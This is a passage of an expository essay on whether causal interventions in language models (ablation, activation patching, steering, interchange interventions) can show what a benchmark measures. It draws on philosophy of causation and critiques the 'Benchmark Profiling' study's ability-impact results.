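Suppose researchers switch off twenty attention heads in Llama, and its score on a reasoning benchmark drops from 81% to 61%. The heads clearly affect the score. But to show that the benchmark is valid for reasoning, the researchers need evidence that the score dropped because Llama got worse at reasoning, rather than at reading or putting answers in the required format.

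### Woodward's conditions

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward set out conditions that a change must meet if it is to reveal whether one thing causes another. Let X be the attribute, Y the test score, and I whatever researchers do to change X. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. I alone sets the value of X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
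2. I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

An intervention I on X may influence Y only along the path I → X → Y. A drug trial without a placebo breaks this rule, because giving patients a pill may help them recover by making them expect to, independently of the drug. Attempts to change a state of mind are often fat-handed in the same way.

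X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention that meets these conditions. When X changes from x′ to x in circumstances B, the size of the effect is

Y(do(X = x), B) − Y(do(X = x′), B)

where "do" means that researchers set the value instead of observing it. A low barometer reading is a good sign that a storm is coming, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down.

The conditions refer to causes, so they can't reduce causation to something simpler. But researchers can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y, so an experiment that relies on them isn't circular.

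### From component to attribute

When X is the output of one attention head, researchers can meet all four conditions almost perfectly. They overwrite the head's output, so nothing else determines it. The software changes no other part of the model directly, so any effect on the answer has to start from that head. If they do this on every question, not just the hard ones, their choice of when to intervene can't bias the result. The wording of the questions and the model's weights stay the same.

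Now let X be reasoning. The same experiment may break the rule against other routes, because the head's output can reach the score through abilities that have nothing to do with reasoning. Suppose the score depends on reasoning R, on format-following F, and on other things E:

Y = βR + γF + E

If ablating a head lowers R by r and F by f, the score falls by βr + γf. The benchmark meets the causal condition for reasoning only if β is not zero. But a drop of 20 points is compatible with β = 0 if γf = 20, so researchers can measure the head's effect on the score precisely and still not know whether the benchmark measures reasoning.

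Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction using refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. If researchers change the activations at some layer and the model refuses more often, they can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't establish that they have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold against a new method of bypassing refusal.

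Researchers therefore also need to argue that the component realises the attribute, meaning that the model's reasoning consists at least partly of what the component does. This argument must not depend on the benchmark whose validity is in question. If the researchers chose their twenty heads because ablating them lowered the benchmark score, the ablation was bound to lower the score, whatever the benchmark measured. The same search on a quiz about film stars would also have found twenty heads, even though the quiz doesn't measure reasoning.

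For addition, part of such an argument exists. Kantamneni and Tegmark had a theory of how a model could add by turning dials, and they found activations with the shape the theory predicts. To validate a benchmark of word problems about shopping, a researcher could damage this structure, confirm that the model now does plain sums badly, and only then test it on the benchmark. The first step is much harder for reasoning, which has no agreed description.

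### Can anyone change the whole without its parts?

If some attention heads realise Llama's ability to add, they are part of that ability rather than a separate cause of it. Philosophers of neuroscience call this relation "constitution" and have argued for years about what kind of experiment could reveal it.

In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for some activity. The part belongs if researchers can change the activity by changing the part, and can change the part by changing the activity. For example, a certain roundworm backs up when touched on the head. If disabling a neuron stops the worm from backing up, and the neuron fires whenever the worm backs up, the neuron is probably part of the mechanism. Blood flow in the brain rises when people work on mental tasks, but it fails the test because, according to Craver,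 people could still do the task if someone prevented the rise.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that nobody can intervene, in Woodward's sense, on a whole with respect to its parts, because the whole can't change unless some part changes too. A touch that makes a mimosa fold its leaves also changes the cells whose collapse makes up the folding, and not by way of the folding. Every attempt to change the whole is therefore fat-handed. A part, however, can change while the whole stays the same.

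The same is true of attributes in AI models. Nobody can weaken Llama's reasoning without changing some of its weights or activations. Woodward responded to this kind of problem in 2011 by exempting routes that run through whatever X depends on for its existence. With this exemption, weakening the twenty heads can count as an intervention on reasoning, but only if Llama's reasoning consists partly of what those heads do, which still needs a separate argument.

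Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest how to gather evidence of constitution. If the parts and the whole merely had a common cause, researchers who kept looking should eventually find a way to change the whole without changing the parts. If they never do, constitution is the best explanation. To apply this to Llama, researchers would try to impair its reasoning in many ways, such as misleading prompts, fine-tuning and damage elsewhere in the network, and check whether each also changed at least one of the twenty heads. The conclusion would always be provisional, because the next method might impair the reasoning without changing any of the heads.

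Craver has since revised the proposal. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, treat the whole as a process that runs from an input to an output, so that researchers never have to intervene on the whole as such. For addition in a language model, their approach would require three experiments:

- Give the model a sum and record whether the component becomes active on the way to the answer.
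- Give it a sum, suppress the component, and see whether the answer changes.
- Activate the component artificially and see whether the answer to a sum comes out.

Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the activity that researchers suppress or produce to be of the same kind as the activity they recorded, and within an overlapping range. For example, brushing a worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and overstimulating that neuron can kill it, but it doesn't follow that brushing a worm kills its neurons.

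Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that this solution gives up what made constitution distinctive, because it only identifies causes that lie between the input and the output. They also point out that it can never show that something is not part of the mechanism. Either kidney alone can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no effect, even though both belong to the mechanism. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that this solution removes the incoherence but reduces constitution to causal mediation.

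This drawback seems acceptable for a validity study, because the causal account requires a causal route from attribute to score, and it doesn't matter much whether philosophers classify the steps along that route as parts or as causes. A more serious problem is that the three experiments concern the process a model uses to answer one question, while an attribute is a lasting property that can differ between models. Researchers still have to say which feature of the process varies between better and worse reasoners.

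### Ablation

To ablate a component, researchers run the model on each test question, replace the component's activation when the computation reaches it, let the run continue, and record the answer. The main choice is what to replace the activation with.

Let c(x) be the component's normal activation on question x, m(x) the model's normal output, and m(x, a) its output when researchers replace c(x) with a. The effect of the ablation is

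Δ = E[L(m(x, a), m(x))]

where L measures how far the altered output is from the normal one, and E stands for the average over questions. Researchers can also compare the outputs with the correct answers, as a benchmark does.

| Method | Replacement a | What Δ estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The loss of the component's whole output, plus any disturbance from an unfamiliar zero |
| Mean ablation | The average of c(x′) over many questions x′ | The loss of what is specific to this question, plus any disturbance from an average that may fit no real question |
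| Resampling ablation | c(x′) for another question x′, chosen at random | The loss of what is specific to this question, plus the effect of false information from another |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that makes Δ as small as possible | The loss of what is specific to this question, with as little disturbance as a constant allows |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the model needed, while spoofing occurs when the replacement value gives the rest of the network false information. For example, a thermostat whose sensor is stuck at zero degrees turns the heating on instead of behaving as if it had no information about the temperature.

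Setting a component's output to zero, called zero ablation, is therefore risky. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Zeroing even a component that is irrelevant to the task can disrupt later components, because they read from a running total to which every component adds. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that, under zero ablation, a stripped-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well.

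Optimal ablation is meant to isolate the effect of deletion. There is no formula for a*, so researchers find it by trial and adjustment. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, starts from the mean and improves on it in up to 1,000 small steps. Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. All four methods remove the same information, so the difference must come from spoofing, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation of a typical component did to performance on the task.

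The constant a* depends on the task, which complicates validity studies. If researchers compare a reasoning benchmark with a grammar test and calculate a separate constant for each, they are testing two differently altered models, and a difference between the results could come from the constants. Using one constant for both tests avoids this, though it will no longer be the best value for either. Mean ablation has the same problem if researchers take a separate average for each test.

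### Activation patching

Ablation affects everything a component does. Patching can be more selective, because researchers choose two prompts that differ in only one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the other prompt, overwriting one component's activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer changes from one city to the other.

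Patching can go in either direction between the "clean" Colosseum prompt and the "corrupted" Louvre prompt. Denoising copies the component's clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to bring back the answer "Rome". Noising copies the corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the model needs the clean activation to keep answering "Rome".

Researchers usually measure the result with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is

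LD = logit("Rome") − logit("Paris")

Suppose it is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted prompt. After researchers patch one component from the clean run into the corrupted run, it is 2.0. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75

or 75%. In terms of probability, the model went from finding Paris about 2.7 times as likely as Rome to finding Rome about 7.4 times as likely as Paris, compared with 20 times on the clean prompt. Had the researchers counted only right and wrong answers, the patch would have looked like a complete success. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference because it is more fine-grained and can also reveal components that work against the right answer. Researchers still use versions of this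 normalised measure, for example in *For What Reason?* (2026), which examines how models represent causation and antithesis.

The 75% doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge about the Colosseum the component holds. Another component might also restore 75%, because the shares don't have to add up to 100%. The 75% also doesn't predict the result of patching in the other direction. If putting the Louvre activation into the clean run lowered the logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.5, the loss would be 12.5% of the gap between the two runs. The component would then be nearly enough to produce the answer but hardly necessary for it.

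Heimersheim and Nanda explain such mismatches with logic gates. If an answer requires both A and B, corrupting either one destroys the answer, but restoring only A does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one does nothing. Researchers who patch in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

Patching experiments also show less about sufficiency than they seem to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In a patching experiment, the rest of the model is still running, and the patched activation already contains the results of all the clean processing before it. A patch near the end of the network may just insert the finished answer. On a logic puzzle, such a patch would restore almost the whole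 logit difference, even though components many layers earlier solved the puzzle.

Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. If the prompts ask for a city and the second is an Italian translation of the first, patching finds the components that represent the language, not those that retrieve the city. It is easy to choose the wrong prompts when testing reasoning. Suppose one prompt is "Ann is taller than Bo, and Bo is taller than Cy. The tallest is", and the other swaps Ann and Bo. Both prompts begin with the name of the tallest person, so a component that copies the first name would restore the right answer without comparing heights. Researchers would also need pairs in which the tallest person is named later.

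### Steering

To get a steering vector v, researchers often collect activations from examples with and without some property, such as polite and rude replies, and subtract one average from the other. They choose a layer, add the vector to its activation h on new prompts, and compare the outputs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. The experiment estimates how the output changes with a push of a given size, at that layer and on those prompts. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on v.

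According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, strength, prompts and model, and a steering vector may make the text less coherent or activate an unintended feature. A vector for "careful reasoning" might only make a model write longer answers. If the benchmark score rose, researchers would have to check whether longer answers alone could have raised it.

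### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions are a form of patching in which researchers first write down the algorithm they think the model uses. The method is part of a theory called causal abstraction, under which an algorithm correctly describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose researchers hypothesize that a model adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two. The base question is 2 + 3 + 4, so S is 5 and the answer is 9. The source question is 6 + 1 + 5, so S is 7 and the answer is 12. The researchers run the hypothesized algorithm on the base question but set S to 7, which gives 7 + 4 = 11. Then they run the network on the base question, replacing the part of its activation that supposedly holds S with the same part from the source run. If the network answers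 11, it behaves as the hypothesis predicts. If it answers 12, the replaced part probably carried the final answer. If it still answers 9, that part probably had no role in the sum.

The value of S may be spread over many numbers in the activation h, so researchers look for a matrix W that rearranges the activation and collects S in one block. The intervention is then

ĥ = W⁻¹[(Id − D)Wh_base + DWh_source]

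The matrix D selects the block for S, and Id is the identity matrix, so Id − D selects everything else. The formula takes S from the source run and the rest from the base run, then converts the result back into the model's own format. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) formally defines interchange intervention accuracy, which is roughly the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree.

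This accuracy estimates how well one algorithm, with one way of locating its variables, predicts the network's response to changes. Of the methods described here, the method comes closest to showing that a component realises an attribute, because researchers must say beforehand what the attribute would consist of. They must still argue that the algorithm counts as "reasoning". A flexible enough search for the block may also find a match for almost any algorithm.

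### Activations outside the normal range

All of these methods can put a network into a state that no real question would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that consist of only two numbers. In the example, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0), and include (r, 0) and (0, r). If researchers combine the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r), they get (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc of natural activations.

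Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods in language models, including patching with a difference between averages and a type of interchange intervention. All three produced activations that diverged from the natural ones. Results from these methods can still be correct. If an activation moves in a direction that the next layer ignores, the move doesn't affect what that layer computes.

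But the divergence can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero, and otherwise to class B. When they added the average difference between the classes to activations from class B, the network switched to A. But for one of the two B inputs, the whole score of 0.5 came from a unit that was inactive on every natural input of either class, so the patch had not made the network recognise A in its usual way. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gave A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so a researcher who tested only the first kind of context would not have noticed the problem.

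*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described a related illusion in patching. The matching condition in Craver's revised proposal would rule out many of these cases, because it requires the activity that researchers produce to resemble naturally occurring activity.

Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers test their interventions in different contexts and report how far the interventions move the activations. As a partial remedy, they tried penalising distance from natural activations during the search for the right block. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange accuracy. In a simulated task, the divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007 on their measure of distance between distributions, and the method generalised better to new classes. They caution that a smaller divergence makes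 hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Controls for a validity study

Researchers need to compare an ablation with others of the same size to tell whether it damaged reasoning in particular or the model in general. In the example with Llama, they could ablate 200 random sets of twenty heads, matched with the original set for layer and typical strength of activation. If only three of the random sets lower Llama's score by 20 points or more, the original heads are unusually important for the benchmark. Joshi and colleagues warn that, without a precise target, even a well-designed measure can favour structure that is no better than a random baseline. Researchers should also measure the drop in score on questions that they didn't use to find the heads, since a search through thousands of sets will produce some that look special by chance.

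Unrelated tasks help show what else the ablation changed. They should be about as hard as the benchmark, because a model that gets 99% on a spelling test can lose a good deal of ability before its score drops. The most useful control may be a version of the benchmark without the reasoning. After the sentences about Ann, Bo and Cy, researchers could add "Ann is the tallest" and then ask who is tallest. The names and format stay the same, but the model only has to read the answer. If ablating the twenty heads lowers Llama's score by 20 points on the original questions and 12 on the easier ones, lost reasoning could account for at most about 8 points, assuming that the effects on reasoning and on everything else simply add up. Researchers should also check that the altered model still writes coherent text, as *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) does when it evaluates steering.

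They can vary the dose as well. Instead of replacing an activation completely, researchers can mix it with the replacement:

a_t = (1 − t)c(x) + ta

The dose t sets the strength of the intervention, from no change at 0 to full ablation at 1. If the component contributes to reasoning, we would expect scores to fall at low doses on problems with many steps, and at higher doses on simpler ones. If scores instead stay level until t = 0.8 and then collapse on every task, that suggests the intervention has pushed the model outside its normal range. This pattern isn't decisive, because the ability itself could have a threshold.

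Researchers should also try to raise the score, because far more changes would make a model worse at a test than better. If strengthening a component improved Llama's answers on new reasoning problems in several formats and left its score on the reading control unchanged, general damage could not explain the result. A higher score on a single multiple-choice test would be much weaker evidence, since the intervention might only have made Llama favour the letter that is most often correct. Failing to raise the score is less informative than failing to lower it, because training may already have set the component close to its best value.

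## Can ablation show which abilities a benchmark measures?

People generally take GSM8K to test mathematical reasoning, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best continuation of a short text, to test common sense. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) used ablation to check labels like these on ten benchmarks. If a benchmark depends on an ability, damaging the parts of a model responsible for that ability should lower the model's score. This is close to the causal condition for validity.

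### How Benchmark Profiling works

Kim and colleagues started with ten abilities, based on the same Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory that Freiesleben recommends. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The other three are recalling details from a passage, recalling facts learned in training, and understanding how people or things in a passage are related. For each ability, they had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In a sample question for quantitative reasoning, Alice has five apples, gives away two and buys three more, and the task is to say how many she has now.

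They then looked for the weights that mattered most for each set of questions. They used the loss L, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting the right answers, and gave each weight θⱼ an importance of

Iⱼ = |(∂L/∂θⱼ) · θⱼ|

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. To get the derivatives, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the questions, then discarded the fine-tuned copy.

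Finally, they made ten copies of the original model, one for each ability. In each copy they set the top 1.024% of the MLP weights for that ability to zero, then ran the ten benchmarks. They had tried shares from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose the smallest that gave what they considered a clear signal for each ability. They left the attention weights alone because zeroing them as well severely impaired the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.3% on GSM8K when intact and 74.2% without its top MLP weights for quantitative reasoning. When they chose the top 1.024% from all the model's weights instead, it scored 9.0%.

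### The Ability Impact Score

To compare benchmarks, Kim and colleagues calculated an Ability Impact Score (AIS) for every pair of ability and benchmark:

AIS = (P_intact − P_ablated) / (P_intact − P_chance)

P_intact and P_ablated are the model's scores before and after the ablation, and P_chance is the score it would get by guessing. An AIS of 1 means the ablation lowered the score to chance, and an AIS of 0 means it did not change the score. A negative AIS means the ablation improved the score.

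Their results for quantitative reasoning are surprising. NQ-Open is a benchmark of factual questions without answer options, and it counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the key. Intact, Llama got 17.89% of these questions right, and after the quantitative ablation it got 13.57%. Guessing is worth nothing on either benchmark, so the scores are

GSM8K: (0.7730 − 0.7422) / 0.7730 = 0.040

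NQ-Open: (0.1789 − 0.1357) / 0.1789 = 0.241

Damage to "quantitative reasoning" lowered the model's mathematics score by 4% and its score for retrieving facts, measured on NQ-Open, by 24%. The NQ-Open score also fell more in percentage points, by 4.3 compared with 3.1 for mathematics.

The paper's full matrix of results gives different values for the same two cells, 0.060 for GSM8K and 0.070 for NQ-Open. The figures for contextual recall also disagree, and Kim and colleagues don't explain why. Performance on NQ-Open falls more in both sets of figures, but the ratio is six to one in the first and only about 1.2 to one in the second.

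### Why would this ablation hurt a test of facts?

The label could be wrong. In one GSM8K problem, a woman works eight hours a day for five days and walks for five minutes in every hour. A copy of Llama with ablated MLP weights multiplied her 480 minutes of work a day by five to get 2,400, then by five days to get 12,000. The right answer is 200. Both multiplications are correct, but the model treated five minutes per hour as five minutes per minute. Perhaps the missing weights had helped it keep track of what the numbers referred to. Keeping track of this takes reading as much as mathematics, and it could matter for factual questions too.

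Ablation could also damage the model's abilities in general. Even 1% of the MLP weights in a model of this size is tens of millions of weights, and many of them probably contribute to more than one ability. The importance formula estimates the effect of removing a single weight, so it could poorly predict the effect of removing so many at once.

Or the damage could be similar on both benchmarks, with NQ-Open being more fragile. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found a difference in fragility between two other benchmarks when it removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, were sensitive to removals across more of the network than scores on HellaSwag were. NQ-Open could be more fragile than GSM8K even though a slip at any step can ruin a GSM8K answer. Llama does poorly on NQ-Open even when intact, and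 a small disturbance may be enough to make it lose a rare fact or add a word that breaks the exact match.

The choice of scale also exaggerates the contrast, because the AIS divides by the intact score, which is low for NQ-Open. With the same accuracies, the odds of a right answer fall by 15% on GSM8K and 28% on NQ-Open, a ratio of less than two to one.

Much of the pattern in the matrix looks like general damage that lowers scores more on some benchmarks than on others. All ten ablations removed the same number of weights, so each can serve as a rough control for the others. On GSM8K, the average AIS across the ten is 0.068, so the quantitative ablation (0.060) did slightly less harm than a typical one. On NQ-Open, both figures are 0.070. The average also varies widely between benchmarks. It is between 0.07 and 0.19 for the four on which the model writes its own answer, and between 0.01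 and 0.05 for the six multiple-choice ones.

General damage can't explain all the results, though. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python code, the AIS is 0.05 for deductive reasoning and 0.33 for semantic relationships. If the ten ablations had all done the same thing, these figures should have been close.

### Do benchmarks depend on the abilities in their labels?

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that labels such as "math" and "logic" leave out much of what the benchmarks measure. Their matrix goes further than this. For six of the ten benchmarks, it is fairly clear which of the ten abilities comes closest to the usual label:

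| Benchmark | Ability closest to its label | AIS for that ability | Average AIS of all ten | Rank among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 0.068 | Joint 6th |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | 0.042 | Joint last |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense reasoning | 0.034 | 0.032 | Joint 4th |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 0.013 | 5th |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 0.045 | 2nd |
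| NQ-Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 0.070 | 4th |

The expected ability never ranks first, and no ablation hurt CommonsenseQA less than the one for common sense. Kim and colleagues interpret such results as findings about the benchmarks, but the CommonsenseQA result could equally mean that the ablation for common sense did not remove common sense. The AIS depends on both the benchmark and the ablation, so we can't tell from a low AIS which one is mislabeled.

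The results on the two Python benchmarks give some reason to doubt the ablations. Kim and colleagues suggest that semantic relationships matter so much on HumanEval because a programmer has to interpret specifications precisely. MBPP problems also start from a written description, so the same should be true of them. Yet on MBPP the ten scores lie between 0.09 and 0.13, with semantic relationships at 0.12 and deductive reasoning at 0.09.

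A few scores are negative. The AIS on LogiQA, which tests whether a model can identify what follows from a passage, is −0.010 for long-term knowledge, −0.007 for semantic relationships and −0.003 for quantitative reasoning. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, two scores are −0.002. Kim and colleagues infer that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance. Outside knowledge, for example, might lead a model to choose a plausible answer that does not follow from the passage.

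The effects seem too small to justify this much theory. Kim and colleagues put the gains on LogiQA at one to two percentage points, but an AIS of −0.010 on a four-choice test implies a gain of at most 0.7 points. On WinoGrande, the gain is at most 0.1 points. The matrix has no margins of error, so these gains may be due to chance. They could also come from the formula for importance, which ignores whether removing a weight would raise or lower the loss, so the top 1.024% can include weights that were making the model's answers worse.

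Kim and colleagues also profiled Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and report that the three models have broadly similar profiles. They rescaled the ten scores for each benchmark and compared the models in pairs on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, with a range from 0.53 to 0.89. They treat 0.5 as the threshold, but even opposite profiles can score well above it. If one model's scores for the ten abilities are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and another's run from 9 down to 0, the order of the abilities is completely reversed, but the similarity is still 0.635. An average of 0.64 is therefore not evidence that the profiles agree.

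### How can anyone validate the diagnostic questions?

The 2,000 questions for each ability are themselves a test. If they don't measure quantitative reasoning, the weights they identify are not the weights for quantitative reasoning, and the AIS for GSM8K measures something else. Validating the questions by ablation would require another set of questions to find the right weights, and that set would need validating too.

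Kim and colleagues tried to stop this regress by asking people which of the ten abilities each question required. Ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, each judged fifty questions. Their choices matched the intended label 92.2% of the time overall, and between 74% and 100% of the time for individual abilities.

This is good evidence that people can tell the ten kinds of question apart, but the format often reveals the kind. A question in the form "Light : Dark :: Truth : ?" is obviously an analogy, yet a model can answer it without reasoning by analogy, because "lie" is the option most closely associated with "truth". The volunteers judged what each question seemed to require, but the effect of an ablation depends on how the model answers it.

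The volunteers also weren't told to check the answers, and at least one answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues gave o4-mini an example of a question about semantic relationships, in which Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher. The answer key listed Alice as Charlie's grandmother, but the right option was "Not related". One bad example doesn't show that the 2,000 questions are bad, but o4-mini was supposed to imitate it.

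*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) argues that format can mislead researchers in another way. Researchers often use a different dataset for each type of reasoning, then find that a simple classifier can identify the type from a model's activations. But the classifier may only have learned to identify the dataset. The model in that paper got 86% of deductive, inductive and abductive problems right, apparently with much the same strategy for all three. Kim and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. Each ability has its own style of question, so the weights they found for induction may be weights for reading sequences.

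The ten sets of weights may also overlap. All the questions are in English and have four options, so weights that help a model choose an option will be important for every ability. The formula adds to the overlap because it multiplies by each weight's size, which is the same in all ten rankings. Kim and colleagues say they found distinct clusters of weights, but they don't report how much the sets overlap.

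They also don't report a control with randomly chosen weights, in the main text or the appendices. Such a control would help, but it would be too lenient, because most weights matter little and zeroing a random 1% might hardly affect the model. A stricter control would zero the 1.024% of weights that matter most for an irrelevant task, such as continuing ordinary news stories.

Kim and colleagues did not run the simplest and most useful additional experiment, which was to give all ten sets of questions to each of the ten ablated models. If the quantitative ablation had lowered scores by twenty points on the quantitative questions and by two on the others, we would at least know that it was selective. Without that result, we don't know whether the ablation damaged the skill those questions test, let alone quantitative reasoning.

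Researchers can stop the regress by starting with tasks about which there is little dispute, such as plain sums, just as physicists studying temperature started with pots over a fire. They can also write several sets of questions for each ability in very different formats, use one set to find the weights to ablate, and test the ablated model on the rest. If the ablation affected performance on every set, the effect would be hard to explain by question format.

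### Audits since Benchmark Profiling

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports several of these checks for five models and six tasks, including addition and the ARC science questions. For each task, it searched for a circuit, the components that matter most for that task. It then compared the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit with the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A larger difference means that the circuits are more specific to their tasks. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the search method. With individual neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

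This is encouraging for Kim and colleagues, who selected weights one at a time rather than in whole layers. But the circuits were not very stable. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's questions made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical question. The two search methods also disagreed. Only 23% of the heads and layers that either method selected for a task were selected by both, whereas one method's circuits for different tasks shared 56%. Another formula for importance might therefore have given GSM8K a quite different profile.

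The strongest evidence that ablation can separate abilities comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of slightly different prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They found the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the right answer, then replaced those neurons' activations while the model worked on a different task.

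Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on another by an average of 25.9% if both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% if they came from different domains. Ablating neurons for language tasks lowered scores by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks from other domains. The results for social reasoning were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant.

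This design limits the regress much more, because neurons identified with one task have to affect other tasks in the same domain. The formal tasks include sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms and short computer programs, whose formats have little in common. Format is a greater worry for physical reasoning, where seven of the nine tasks use the same template. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but not for the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the separation depends on reasoning and not just on vocabulary.

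Their results also suggest that Kim and colleagues may have removed too many weights. When Han and colleagues ablated 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within a domain was nine times the loss across domains. The ratio fell to 4.7 at 1% and 2.6 at 5%. Removing a larger share of weights may well reduce selectivity in a similar way, although neurons and weights aren't directly comparable.

The size of the effects depends on the ablation method. Han and colleagues usually patched in activations from the other prompt of the pair, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered scores by 32.9 points within formal reasoning and 2.7 points elsewhere. Mean ablation lowered them by 8.0 and 0.6 points. The ratio between the two drops is about the same for both methods, so the choice of method affects estimates of how much a score depends on the neurons more than conclusions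 about whether two tasks share them.

*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) concludes that mathematical reasoning relies on neurons that respond selectively to computer code, although the problems in GSM8K, the benchmark it used, are in English. Switching off these neurons lowered GSM8K scores by 17.3 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 24.0 in Llama-3.2-3B and 16.0 in Mistral-7B, after subtracting the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons. Switching off neurons selective for Spanish did no more harm than switching off random ones.

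The random control makes this better evidence than an AIS, but the neurons are called "code" neurons only because researchers used code to find them. They might process digits or brackets, or help the model work through steps in order. If they help it work through steps, the result supports the claim that GSM8K measures reasoning. If they process digits, much of the loss might come from the model having trouble reading the problem.

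Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, compared benchmarks without intervening on the models. On each of three benchmarks, they found the directions in 50 models' activations that best distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These directions were similar across models on the same benchmark, but almost unrelated between benchmarks. This suggests that a benchmark's score reflects something particular to that benchmark, which could be an ability or only a style of question. Without an intervention, we also can't tell whether the models use these directions to answer.

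Researchers can also check any of these methods against a model's behaviour outside the benchmark. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition on whether interpretability can distinguish models that solve hard reasoning problems by stable methods from models whose strategies fail when the problems vary in a structured way. Researchers could test an audit of GSM8K similarly, by using a model's ablation profile to predict how it will do on altered versions of the problems and then running the model on them.

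## Have reasoning and knowledge been separated inside a model?

Han and colleagues found that language and several kinds of reasoning depend on largely different neurons, but they did not include factual recall. For benchmarks, the separation of reasoning from knowledge matters most, because the usual rival explanation for a good reasoning score is that the model remembered the answer. If researchers could remove a model's knowledge and leave its reasoning intact, and could also do the reverse, they would have a double dissociation, a kind of evidence that neuropsychologists have relied on for decades. They could then run GSM8K on both altered models and see which loss lowered the score more.

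### Why two opposite deficits are better than one

Suppose a stroke leaves someone unable to solve logic puzzles but still able to answer questions about history. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or puzzles may be harder, in which case any moderate injury would affect them first.

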